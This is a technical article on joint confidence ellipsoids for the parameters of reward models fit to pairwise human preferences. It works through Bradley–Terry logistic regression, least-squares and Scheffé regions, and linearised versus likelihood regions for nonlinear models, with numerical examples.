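# Joint confidence ellipsoids for the parameters of reward models learned from human preferences

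## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and joint confidence regions

A reward model is a statistical model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human judgements and then use the rewards to train or steer a language model. The estimated parameters of a reward model have sampling error, because another batch of judgements from the same people would have produced somewhat different values. A joint confidence region describes this error for all the parameters at once. It is a set of parameter values, computed from the data by a method whose sets contain the true parameter vector in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The most common form is an ellipsoid around the estimates.

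Most reward models come without any description of their uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which sets up a common framework for reward models that do report it, notes that the usual training pipeline relies on point predictions and neglects the error that comes from fitting a finite dataset drawn from the enormous domain of natural language. If one answer scores 1.3 and another 1.1, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the first answer is better or the gap is estimation noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) treats this problem as a hypothesis test.

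### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. Lambert (2025) outlines the method in three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

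Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the human judgements are usually comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president was, one language model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's preference make up one data point.

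A fitted reward model can guide a language model in two ways. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score, normally with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Best-of-N sampling involves no further training. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, including any that the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

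To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x,y₁) and r(x,y₂), it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Liu, Lu and Sun derive the same formula by assuming that each annotator perceives the reward of each response plus independent Gumbel noise, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between two such noise terms follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ. Rewards have no natural scale, so the model expresses them relative to noise of a fixed size. They also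 have no natural zero, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

The reward function itself is usually a language model with its output layer removed and a small linear layer put in its place. The network reads the prompt and response and arrives at a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at its last token. Call this list the feature vector φ(x,y). A linear reward head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

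r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

The parameters are the weights θ, and their number, d, is large. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, all language models of earlier generations. A confidence region for the head alone therefore has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the estimates of 4,096 weights have about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances.

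Putting the linear head into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a useful simplification. The reward gap is θ·φ(x,y₁) − θ·φ(x,y₂), which equals θ·z, where

z = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂)

is the feature difference. The probability of preferring y₁ is then σ(θ·z), and nothing else about the pair matters. Two comparisons on unrelated prompts that happen to share the same z carry identical information about θ. Any feature on which the two responses agree contributes a zero.

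Fitting is by maximum likelihood: the estimate θ̂ is the parameter vector under which the observed choices would have been most probable. With n comparisons, and with sᵢ equal to +1 when the annotator of pair i chose the first response and −1 otherwise, θ̂ maximises

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(sᵢ θ·zᵢ).

The pairwise comparison model is a logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. Machine-learning code fits it by minimising the negative log-likelihood. A pair adds only 0.05 to this loss if the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, but 3.05 if it scores the chosen response 3 points below.

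All this treats the features φ as given. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) state this assumption explicitly in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fix the features and fit only the last layer, but acknowledge that reward training could also change the features in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. With φ fixed, θ has a definite meaning and the classical theory of logistic regression can be used. If the features also changed during training, a confidence region for the last layer's parameters needs a separate justification.

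### What 95% refers to

A 95% joint confidence region is a set of parameter vectors computed from a dataset by a rule. Over repeated samples, the rule should produce a set that contains the true θ 95% of the time, whatever the true θ is. The actual share of samples in which the set contains θ is the rule's coverage. Coverage can differ from the stated level, and will if the data violate the rule's assumptions.

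For a reward model, "repeated samples" means something like collecting new choices from the same pool of annotators on the same prompts and pairs of responses. Each new set of labels gives a new θ̂ and a new region around it, while the true vector θ stays fixed. Over a thousand repetitions, a valid 95% rule yields about 950 regions that contain θ.

The 95% in a 95% confidence region is the probability, before the data are collected, that the procedure will produce a region containing θ. It does not follow that θ lies in the region actually computed with probability 95%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) show this in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* with an artificial procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous population. The procedure draws two observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and the empty set otherwise. It covers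 the true mean in exactly 50% of samples, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But anyone who sees the result knows whether it contains the mean, because the whole line always does and the empty set never does. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, also said that coverage describes the procedure before the data are seen.

We need a prior distribution to give the probability that θ lies in this particular region. The prior describes which parameter values were plausible before the comparisons were collected. The result is a Bayesian credible region, which differs in meaning from a confidence region even when the two nearly coincide. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, which is the condition people most often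 forget. For reward models, these assumptions include the Bradley–Terry formula and the independence of the labels. Experts, too, have long mistaken confidence intervals for probability statements about the parameter. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, mentions a 1999 study that endorsed the statement that a confidence interval gives the range where the true mean "is likely to reside".

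According to *Tests and Confidence Sets for Multiple Coefficients* (2015), lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, a user who has computed a 95% confidence region can conclude that at least one of three things is true: the region contains the true parameters, the data were of a kind that had at most a 5% chance of occurring, or the model is wrong.

Regression software typically prints a separate confidence interval for each coefficient. Together, these intervals form a box around the whole parameter vector, but the box's joint coverage is lower than the confidence level of each interval. Each 95% interval misses its own parameter in 5% of samples, and the misses need not fall in the same samples, so with two parameters the box can miss up to 10% of the time. For q parameters at error rate α, the guaranteed coverage is only 1 − qα, which at the 95% level reaches zero at 20 parameters.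 With 768 parameters and independent errors, the chance that every interval contains its parameter is 0.95 to the power 768, or about 8 in a quintillion.

A simple repair is to widen each interval until its error rate is α/q, which keeps the chance that any of them misses to at most α. For 768 normally distributed estimates, each interval then extends about four standard errors either side of the estimate instead of two. The resulting box has the stated coverage, but it ignores correlations between the errors, which are often present in reward models. Suppose that one feature tracks the length of a response and another the number of bullet points, and that longer responses nearly always have more bullets. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference. If each estimate has a standard error of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the sum has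 a standard error of 0.45 and the difference one of 1.95. Raising both weights by 1.5 stays inside the box, although it shifts the sum by 3, nearly seven of its standard errors. A confidence ellipsoid for the two weights excludes that point. The ellipsoid is narrow in the direction of the sum and long in the direction of the difference, because its shape depends on the covariances of the estimates as well as their variances.

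### Parameters, reward differences and choices

Whether a set of comparisons is enough to determine a reward model depends on whether one needs the model's parameters, the reward differences between responses, or only which response is best.

The comparisons can fail to determine the parameters θ in two ways. With few comparisons the estimate is noisy, but the confidence region shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. There may also be many reward functions that fit equally well however large n becomes, in which case statisticians say that the parameter is not identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for several kinds of training data.

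A case with two features shows how this happens and why it may be harmless. Suppose the first feature records whether a response is in English, the second records whether it cites a source, and every response in the dataset is in English. The two responses in a pair can then differ only in whether they cite a source, so the first entry of every z is zero. The weight on English never enters the likelihood, and the observed choices are equally probable whether it is 0 or 1,000. If annotators choose the sourced answer 73% of the time, the estimated weight on sources is about 1, and more comparisons will make that estimate more precise. The data therefore don't determine θ as a whole, and a joint region for the two weights is an infinitely long strip. But they still determine the reward difference between any two English responses, because it is either zero or the weight on sources, up to sign.

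Zhu and colleagues use the same features, (1,1) for one response and (1,0) for the other, to illustrate that a confidence bound on the reward of the first response alone can become arbitrarily wide, while a bound on its reward relative to the second stays finite. If the system later has to compare an English answer with a French one, however, the reward difference involves the weight on English, about which the comparisons provide no information. Whether the comparisons determine a reward difference therefore depends on the responses involved. Features in real hidden states are not this simple, but the same problem occurs whenever some weighted combination of features has the same value for both responses in every pair.

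Choosing the best response is less demanding in one respect, because it depends only on the order of the rewards. If a valid interval for the reward difference between two answers runs from 0.4 to 3.0, the size of the advantage is very uncertain, but the choice is clear. More generally, Skalse and colleagues state that ambiguity in the reward is tolerable for a given use if all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same result.

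In another respect, choosing a response is harder, because the choice depends on the responses with the highest estimated scores, and annotators may have compared those least. Zhu and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error of the reward differences predicted by θ̂, taken over the pairs in the dataset, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also construct a problem with only four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward for every sample size above one. The two results are compatible because a rarely compared response hardly affects the average over the dataset, but a single chance label in its favor can give it the highest estimated reward. In the same problem, if the response with the highest lower confidence bound is picked instead, the loss shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

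## Computing the ellipsoid in linear least squares

The standard confidence ellipsoid comes from linear regression with normally distributed errors, where its coverage is exact at any sample size. Suppose that annotators gave each response a numerical rating instead of choosing between two responses. The n ratings would form a vector y, the features of the rated responses would form the rows of a matrix X with p columns, and the model would be

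y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the p unknown weights and ε the n errors. (Regression texts write β and p for what a linear reward head calls θ and d.) The 95% confidence region for β is the set of all vectors b that satisfy

(b − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(b − β̂) ≤ p s² F(p, n − p).

Here β̂ is the least-squares estimate, s² is an estimate of the error variance, and F(p, n − p) is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose.

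### Deriving the region

Dufour (2024), in *Classical linear model*, builds the region up from numbered assumptions, and the first steps are pure algebra. For any candidate b, let S(b) = (y − Xb)ᵀ(y − Xb) be the sum of its squared errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives the equations XᵀXβ̂ = Xᵀy. The assumption of full column rank enters here. If no column of X is a linear combination of the others, XᵀX has an inverse and the only solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The residuals y − Xβ̂ are orthogonal to every column of X, so the cross terms vanish when we expand S(b) around β̂:

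S(b) = S(β̂) + (b − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(b − β̂).

The left side of the region's inequality is therefore the increase in the sum of squared residuals when b replaces β̂. The ellipsoid contains every parameter vector whose sum of squares exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount, which the remaining steps compute.

Substituting the model for y gives β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. This step requires that we know X without error. If the errors also have mean zero whatever the values in X, the estimates centre on β. Their covariance matrix is

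(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ E[εεᵀ] X(XᵀX)⁻¹.

The errors are independent and have equal variance σ², so the off-diagonal entries of E[εεᵀ] are zero and every diagonal entry is σ². The covariance of β̂ then reduces to σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Because β̂ is a linear function of ε, it is normal when the errors are normal.

The sum of squares at the true β exceeds its minimum, S(β̂), by (β̂ − β)ᵀXᵀX(β̂ − β), which equals εᵀPε, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. P projects onto the p-dimensional column space of X, so εᵀPε is the squared length of the part of ε in that space. S(β̂) is the squared length of the rest of ε, which lies in the perpendicular space of n − p dimensions. If we rotate the axes to line up with these two spaces, the coordinates of ε are still independent normal variables with variance σ². Then εᵀPε is the sum of p squared coordinates, and S(β̂) is the sum of the other n − p. Divided by σ², they follow chi-squared distributions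 with p and n − p degrees of freedom, and they are independent because they share no coordinate.

We don't know σ², but it cancels in the ratio

[(β̂ − β)ᵀXᵀX(β̂ − β)/p] / [S(β̂)/(n − p)].

The denominator is s², and a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, follows the F distribution by definition. The ratio is therefore at most F(p, n − p) in 95% of samples, and multiplying through by p s² gives the region. This holds only if n exceeds p, because otherwise there are no residual degrees of freedom for estimating the error variance.

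The factor p is easy to omit. *Tests and Confidence Sets for Multiple Coefficients* starts from the version with known σ², which uses the chi-squared percentile, and replaces that percentile with F when s² replaces σ², but the correct replacement is p times F. With two parameters and five observations, omitting the factor lowers the coverage from 95% to 88%, and the loss is greater with more parameters. When n − p is large, p F(p, n − p) is close to the chi-squared percentile, so either can be used.

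### Axis directions and lengths

The matrix XᵀX has p perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p. Moving a distance t away from β̂ along vⱼ raises the sum of squares by λⱼt². The ellipsoid's axes therefore point along the eigenvectors, and the half-length of axis j is

√(p s² F(p, n − p) / λⱼ).

The singular value decomposition of X gives the same axes. Its right singular vectors are the vⱼ and its singular values are the square roots of the λⱼ, so the length of each axis is inversely proportional to the corresponding singular value. Decomposing X directly is numerically safer than forming XᵀX first, because forming the product squares the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

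Each λⱼ is the sum of the squared projections of the data rows onto vⱼ. The confidence region is narrow in directions where the data spread widely. *Elliptical Insights* (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013) shows this for two predictors by drawing one ellipse around the data and another around the estimated coefficients. The second ellipse is the first rotated by 90 degrees and rescaled.

This is why nearly collinear columns stretch the region. For two predictors with mean zero, equal spread and correlation r, the eigenvalue for the sum of the two coefficients is proportional to 1 + r, and the eigenvalue for their difference is proportional to 1 − r. The ellipse is therefore √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) times as long as it is wide. That ratio is 4.4 at r = 0.9 (the case of response length and bullet points), 14 at r = 0.99 and 45 at r = 0.999. At r = 1 the smaller eigenvalue is zero, and the region is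 unbounded in the direction of the difference. Friendly and colleagues note that the region is also unbounded whenever there are more parameters than observations.

Axis lengths also depend on units. Kulich (2024), in *NMSA407 Linear Regression*, gives the example of converting a predictor from kilometres to metres, which makes its coefficient 1,000 times smaller without changing its influence. The same conversion shrinks the ellipsoid along that coordinate. A long axis therefore indicates weak data only if the columns of X are on comparable scales.

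### A straight line through five points

Let x run from 1 to 5, with observed y values of 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8 and 10.0. X has a column of ones for the intercept and a column of x values. XᵀX has diagonal entries 5 and 55 and off-diagonal entries of 15. Least squares gives an intercept of 0.09 and a slope of 1.97. The squared residuals sum to 0.091, and dividing by n − p = 3 gives s² = 0.0303. The 95th percentile of F with 2 and 3 degrees of freedom is 9.55, so the right side of the inequality is 2 × 0.0303 × 9.55 ≈ 0.579.

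The eigenvalues of XᵀX are 59.15 and 0.845, which give semi-axes of length √(0.579/59.15) ≈ 0.099 and √(0.579/0.845) ≈ 0.828. The long axis points in the direction (0.96, −0.27). Along this axis, a higher intercept goes with a lower slope, because a line that starts higher must rise more slowly to pass through the same points.

The separate 95% intervals use the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose multiplier is 3.18. The intercept has a standard error of 0.183 and an interval from −0.49 to 0.67. The slope has a standard error of 0.055 and an interval from 1.79 to 2.15. An intercept of 0.49 and a slope of 2.09 both lie inside. For the pair, however, the deviation from the estimate is (0.40, 0.12), and the quadratic form is

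5(0.40)² + 2 × 15(0.40)(0.12) + 55(0.12)² = 3.03,

more than five times the limit of 0.579. The point is well outside the ellipse.

The ellipse contains exactly those lines whose squared residuals sum to at most 0.091 + 0.579 = 0.670.

| Line | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed y | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 | |
| 0.09 + 1.97x (least squares) | 2.06 | 4.03 | 6.00 | 7.97 | 9.94 | 0.091 |
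| 0.49 + 2.09x | 2.58 | 4.67 | 6.76 | 8.85 | 10.94 | 3.123 |
| 0.80 + 1.77x | 2.57 | 4.34 | 6.11 | 7.88 | 9.65 | 0.552 |

The line with intercept 0.49 and slope 2.09 passes above all five points. Either change would be acceptable if the other parameter compensated by moving the opposite way, but here both changes raise the line. In the last row, the intercept and slope both fall outside their separate intervals, but the line fits well enough for the pair to lie inside the ellipse.

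Much of the ellipse's elongation comes from where we put the zero of x. If we measure x from its mean of 3, the first parameter becomes the height of the line at x = 3, XᵀX becomes diagonal with entries 5 and 10, and the semi-axes become 0.340 and 0.241. The region still contains the same lines. The excluded line has a height of 6.76 at x = 3, nearly ten standard errors from the estimate of 6.00, so in these coordinates a separate interval for the height is enough to rule it out.

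### Intervals for every linear combination

Often we want an interval for some weighted sum of the parameters, hᵀβ. The height of the line at x = 3 is such a sum, with h = (1, 3), and so is the difference between two ratings that a linear model predicts. Projecting the ellipsoid onto the direction h gives an interval. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of hᵀ(b − β̂) over the ellipsoid is the square root of p s² F(p, n − p) · hᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹h. Since √(s² hᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹h) is the standard error of hᵀβ̂, the projected interval is

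hᵀβ̂ ± √(p F(p, n − p)) × standard error of hᵀβ̂.

These are Scheffé intervals. The lecture notes *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals* prove that β lies in the ellipsoid if and only if, for every h, the interval for hᵀβ contains its true value. The infinitely many intervals therefore all contain their true values simultaneously in 95% of samples. This lets us choose h after looking at the data, which would invalidate an ordinary t interval.

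In the example, the Scheffé multiplier is √(2 × 9.55) = 4.37, compared with 3.18 for a single t interval. The intercept's interval widens to −0.71 to 0.89 and the slope's to 1.73 to 2.21. The point (0.49, 2.09) is inside both, as it was inside the narrower ones. But the Scheffé interval for the height at x = 3 runs from 5.66 to 6.34, and the point implies 6.76. Reporting only the intervals for the individual parameters discards the information that excludes the point. Those intervals form a box that encloses the ellipsoid, so *Construction Of A Conservative Confidence Region* (1994) gives the box a joint coverage of at least the stated level.

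Scheffé intervals are a poor choice when only a few combinations matter. The alternative is the Bonferroni method, which gave the widened box for 768 weights. In the five-point example, the Bonferroni multiplier for two combinations is 4.18, slightly below Scheffé's 4.37, but for three it rises to 4.86, so Scheffé is better. In high dimensions the gap is much larger. The Bonferroni multiplier for the 768-weight box was about 4, whereas the Scheffé multiplier for 768 parameters and a large sample is about 29, because it covers every possible direction in the 768-dimensional space.

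There is a middle course if we can name the combinations of interest in advance. Put q of them, none a linear combination of the others, in the rows of a matrix R. Dufour derives the region for Rβ directly:

(Rβ̂ − r)ᵀ[R(XᵀX)⁻¹Rᵀ]⁻¹(Rβ̂ − r) ≤ q s² F(q, n − p),

where r is a candidate value of Rβ. The multiplier now depends on q instead of p. For two combinations and a large sample it is 2.45, however many other parameters the model has.

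### What a large sample relaxes

In a large sample, β̂ is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, even when the errors are not. Kulich proves that the region's coverage approaches 95% as n grows, provided that the observations are independent, the errors have the same finite variance, and XᵀX/n converges to an invertible matrix.

When the experimenter fixes the values in X, approximate normality also requires that no single observation dominate the fit. The leverage of observation i, which is the i-th diagonal entry of P, is the amount by which its fitted value moves when yᵢ rises by one unit. Huber showed in 1973 that β̂ becomes normal if and only if the largest leverage tends to zero. In the five-point example, the two end points each have a leverage of 0.6, so the exact 95% coverage there depends on normal errors. Leverages always average p/n, so Huber's condition fails if the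 number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of observations.

The number of observations needed to rely on the central limit theorem depends on the model. Kulich suggests that 25 may be enough for a straight line, even with strongly non-normal errors, but that models with many predictors may need hundreds or thousands. With a small dataset, we can neither rely on the theorem nor check whether the errors are normal.

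Collecting more data does not correct for violations of the other assumptions. Independence is the easiest to violate by accident. If we enter each of the five points twice, the estimates stay the same, but XᵀX doubles and the residual degrees of freedom rise from 3 to 8. The long semi-axis falls from 0.828 to 0.346, although we have added no information. Partial dependence has the same but smaller effect, and collecting more observations with the same dependence leaves the region too small.

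Collecting more data also does not correct for unequal error variances. Suppose we repeat the five-point design many times and the error variance is four times as large at x = 1 and x = 5 as at the other three points. The end points have the most influence on the slope, but s² averages the variance over all five points, so a nominal 95% interval for the slope covers the true value only about 89% of the time. Yan and Su (2011) propose replacement intervals for combinations of group means because Scheffé's intervals do not keep their stated error rate when the groups' variances differ.

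Errors in X move the centre of the region, whereas noise in y only makes the region larger. Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. If the noise is as variable as the predictor, the slope in a one-predictor regression converges to half its true value, and a growing sample shrinks the ellipsoid around the wrong point. Noise in one predictor also biases the other coefficients. Friendly and colleagues use invented data on heart damage, coffee and stress, in which coffee looks harmful on its own but has a slightly negative coefficient once stress is in the model. As they add noise to the stress measurements, the coefficient for coffee moves back towards the misleading value it has without stress.

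If one column is always the sum of two others, adding more rows with the same pattern does not restore full column rank. Kulich's remedy is to drop the redundant column, which changes the meaning of the remaining coefficients but not the fitted values.

### Errors with a known covariance

If we know how the errors vary and correlate, we can transform the problem into one that meets the assumptions. Let the errors have covariance σ²V, where V is a known invertible matrix and σ² an unknown scale. Factor V as LLᵀ, for example by the Cholesky decomposition, and multiply the model by L⁻¹:

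L⁻¹y = L⁻¹Xβ + L⁻¹ε.

The new errors have covariance σ²I, so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The earlier derivation applies with L⁻¹y and L⁻¹X in place of y and X, and gives the generalised least-squares estimate

β̂_V = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

and the region

(b − β̂_V)ᵀXᵀV⁻¹X(b − β̂_V) ≤ p s_V² F(p, n − p),

where s_V² = (y − Xβ̂_V)ᵀV⁻¹(y − Xβ̂_V)/(n − p). If V is the complete covariance, with no unknown scale, the right side becomes the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. The axes now come from the eigenvectors of XᵀV⁻¹X.

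A diagonal V gives weighted least squares, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to its error variance. Off-diagonal entries reduce the weight of repeated ratings whose errors are positively correlated. For example, two ratings of the same response whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 contribute as much to XᵀV⁻¹X as 1.33 independent ratings, whereas the ordinary formula counts them as two.

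The coverage is exact only if V is correct and was not estimated from the same data. If V is estimated, the F distribution is an approximation. A wrong V can give the region the wrong size and shape at any sample size. The variance of binary preference labels depends on the parameters themselves, so no V fixed in advance can describe it.

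## Extending the ellipsoid to nonlinear models

The least-squares ellipsoid relies on predictions that are linear in the parameters. Preference probabilities are nonlinear because σ(θ·z) flattens out as θ·z grows, and rewards are also nonlinear in the weights if the network's features change during training. The usual solution is to linearize the model at the estimate and then apply the linear formula. This gives an ellipsoid, but its coverage is only approximate and can be well below 95% in small samples.

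The approximation is easiest to study with numerical ratings and independent normal errors of equal variance, as in the linear case. The only change is that a smooth function f(β) replaces Xβ:

y = f(β) + ε.

### Linearising at the estimate

Let β̂ minimise the sum of squares S(b) = (y − f(b))ᵀ(y − f(b)). The Jacobian J is the n × p matrix of first derivatives at β̂, with ∂fᵢ/∂βⱼ in row i and column j. Close to the estimate,

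f(b) ≈ f(β̂) + J(b − β̂).

The derivative of S is zero at its minimum, so Jᵀ(y − f(β̂)) = 0 and the cross terms vanish as they did in the linear case:

S(b) ≈ S(β̂) + (b − β̂)ᵀJᵀJ(b − β̂).

From here we copy the linear argument with J in place of X. The linearised 95% region is

(b − β̂)ᵀJᵀJ(b − β̂) ≤ p s² F(p, n − p), with s² = S(β̂)/(n − p).

The ellipsoid's axes point along the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, and J needs full column rank. As with X, decomposing J is numerically safer than forming JᵀJ. Boggs and Donaldson (1989), in *The Computation and Use of the Asymptotic Covariance Matrix*, factor J into a matrix with orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix R, then compute the inverse of JᵀJ as R⁻¹(R⁻¹)ᵀ.

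The linear approximation drops the second derivatives of f. If we keep them, JᵀJ becomes

H = JᵀJ − Σᵢ eᵢGᵢ,

where eᵢ is the i-th residual and Gᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ. There are therefore three linearised covariance estimates in use: s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, s²H⁻¹ and s²H⁻¹JᵀJH⁻¹. Software may choose between them without asking. According to the documentation for SAS's *The NLIN Procedure*, the program uses H if the user fits the model by Newton's method and JᵀJ for its other fitting methods. The three nearly agree when the residuals are small or f is almost linear. JᵀJ needs only first derivatives and cannot have negative eigenvalues. Whichever we choose, the region is an ellipsoid centred on β̂, and that can be the wrong shape.

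### Likelihood regions and exact regions

In the linear model, the ellipsoid contained every parameter vector whose sum of squares was within a fixed distance of the minimum. We can use that as the definition and skip the linear approximation:

S(b) − S(β̂) ≤ p s² F(p, n − p).

With normal errors, parameter vectors with equal sums of squares have equal likelihood, so this is a likelihood region. It can be curved or lopsided, and its coverage is still approximate in general. Some texts call it "exact" because its boundary involves no linearisation, but *Nonlinear Regression Analysis* (2024) warns about this usage. In *Confidence Regions in Non-linear Estimation*, Beale (1960) nevertheless preferred likelihood regions to any known region with exact coverage if the model was only moderately nonlinear. He also proposed a numerical measure of nonlinearity and a way to enlarge the region in doubtful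 cases.

Regions with exact coverage do exist. For a candidate b, let J(b) be the Jacobian at b and P(b) the projection onto its columns. Split the candidate's residuals r = y − f(b) into the part P(b)r and the remainder, and keep b if

[‖P(b)r‖²/p] / [‖r − P(b)r‖²/(n − p)] ≤ F(p, n − p).

At the true β, r is ε and P(β) is a fixed projection, so the ratio follows the F distribution whatever the shape of f. Statisticians call this the lack-of-fit method. It can retain parameter values that fit badly, because P(b)r is zero at any stationary point of S, including a maximum, and the candidate passes. *A Classification of Nonlinear Regression Models and Parameter Confidence Regions* (Pázman, 1992) advises against the method even though it is exact in every model with normal errors. The variance estimate in the denominator is large at distant, poorly fitting candidates, which makes them look acceptable.

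The linearised region needs only one Jacobian and one matrix factorisation, and we can report it as an estimate and a covariance matrix. Drawing a likelihood region requires evaluating f at many parameter vectors. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 points for two parameters and 10 billion for five. Boggs and Donaldson add that likelihood regions can be unbounded or fall into separate pieces, and that it is awkward to publish enough information for a reader to reconstruct one. The lack-of-fit method also needs a new Jacobian and projection at every point. But checking whether a particular b lies in the likelihood region takes a single evaluation of S(b), however many parameters there are.

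### A decay rate from four measurements

Suppose a fraction e^(−βx) of a substance remains after x hours. Two measurements after one hour give 0.70 and 0.30, and two after two hours give 0.45 and 0.05. The pairs average 0.50 and 0.25, which the curve with β̂ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 fits exactly. The squared residuals sum to 0.16, so s² = 0.16/3 = 0.0533. With one parameter and three residual degrees of freedom, F is 10.13 and the permitted increase in the sum of squares is 0.540.

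The derivative of e^(−βx) with respect to β is −xe^(−βx), which equals −0.5 for all four measurements at the estimate. JᵀJ is therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the linearised interval is 0.693 ± √0.540, or −0.04 to 1.43.

For the likelihood interval, we look for the values of β at which the actual sum of squares reaches 0.16 + 0.540 = 0.700. They are 0.21 and 3.14. The two intervals disagree about plausible decay rates in both directions:

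| β | Actual sum of squares | Linearised sum of squares | In the likelihood interval? | In the linearised interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.785 | 0.640 | No | Yes |
| 0.693 | 0.160 | 0.160 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.533 | 1.868 | Yes | No |

At β = 0 nothing decays, so the model predicts 1 for every measurement and fits the data very badly. The linearised interval includes this value because the linear approximation underestimates how quickly the fit worsens as β falls. As β rises, the predictions level off near zero, so raising it from 2 to 3 changes them very little. The data therefore rule out slow decay much more firmly than fast decay, which a symmetric interval cannot represent.

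The lack-of-fit interval starts at 0.20 and has no upper limit. As β goes to infinity, which corresponds to instantaneous decay, the predictions go to zero and the sum of squares goes to 0.785. The component along the tangent direction is 0.5, which leaves 0.285 for estimating the variance, so the ratio is 0.5/(0.285/3) = 5.3, below the cutoff of 10.13. The likelihood method uses the variance estimate from the best fit instead, so its ratio is (0.785 − 0.16)/0.0533 = 11.7, and instantaneous decay is excluded.

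### Intrinsic and parameter-effects curvature

As b varies, the prediction vector f(b) traces a surface in n-dimensional space. Linearisation assumes that this surface can be replaced by its tangent plane at f(β̂), and that equal steps in the parameters produce equal steps across the plane. Either assumption can fail, and Bates and Watts (1980) measured the two failures separately in *Relative Curvature Measures of Nonlinearity*.

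Imagine moving away from β̂ at constant speed in a direction v. The predictions start with velocity Jv and acceleration

a(v) = Σⱼₖ vⱼvₖ ∂²f/∂βⱼ∂βₖ.

If P is the projection onto the tangent plane, the curvatures are the largest values, over all directions v, of

intrinsic: ‖(I − P)a(v)‖ / ‖Jv‖²

parameter-effects: ‖Pa(v)‖ / ‖Jv‖².

Intrinsic curvature comes from acceleration perpendicular to the tangent plane, which occurs when the surface bends. It depends on the model and the design, and reparameterizing the model does not change it. Parameter-effects curvature comes from acceleration within the tangent plane. It measures how unevenly the parameter values are spread over the surface, as when the lines of constant β bunch together, bend or fan out.

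Bates and Watts multiply both curvatures by s√p, which makes them independent of the units of the data and the parameters. They consider the linear approximation acceptable if both scaled curvatures are below 1/√F(p, n − p). The linearised region corresponds to a disc of radius s√(p F) on the tangent plane, and a scaled curvature times √F is the disc's radius divided by the radius of curvature. At the edge of the disc, the departure from linearity, as a fraction of the disc's radius, is about half that ratio. The cutoff of 1/√F therefore corresponds to a departure of about 50%. A stricter limit of 0.3 for the curvature times √F, given on the help page for *rms.curv*, an R function that computes root-mean-square versions of both curvatures, corresponds to about 15%.

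In the decay example, the vector a has entries x²e^(−βx), which are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 at the estimate. The tangent direction has four equal entries, so the component of a along it has length 1.5 and the perpendicular component has length 0.5. Since ‖J‖² is 1, these are also the two curvatures. Multiplying by s = 0.231 gives 0.35 for the parameter-effects curvature, which exceeds the cutoff of 1/√10.13 = 0.31, and 0.12 for the intrinsic curvature, which is below it. However, the intrinsic curvature multiplied by √F is 0.37, which would fail the stricter limit.

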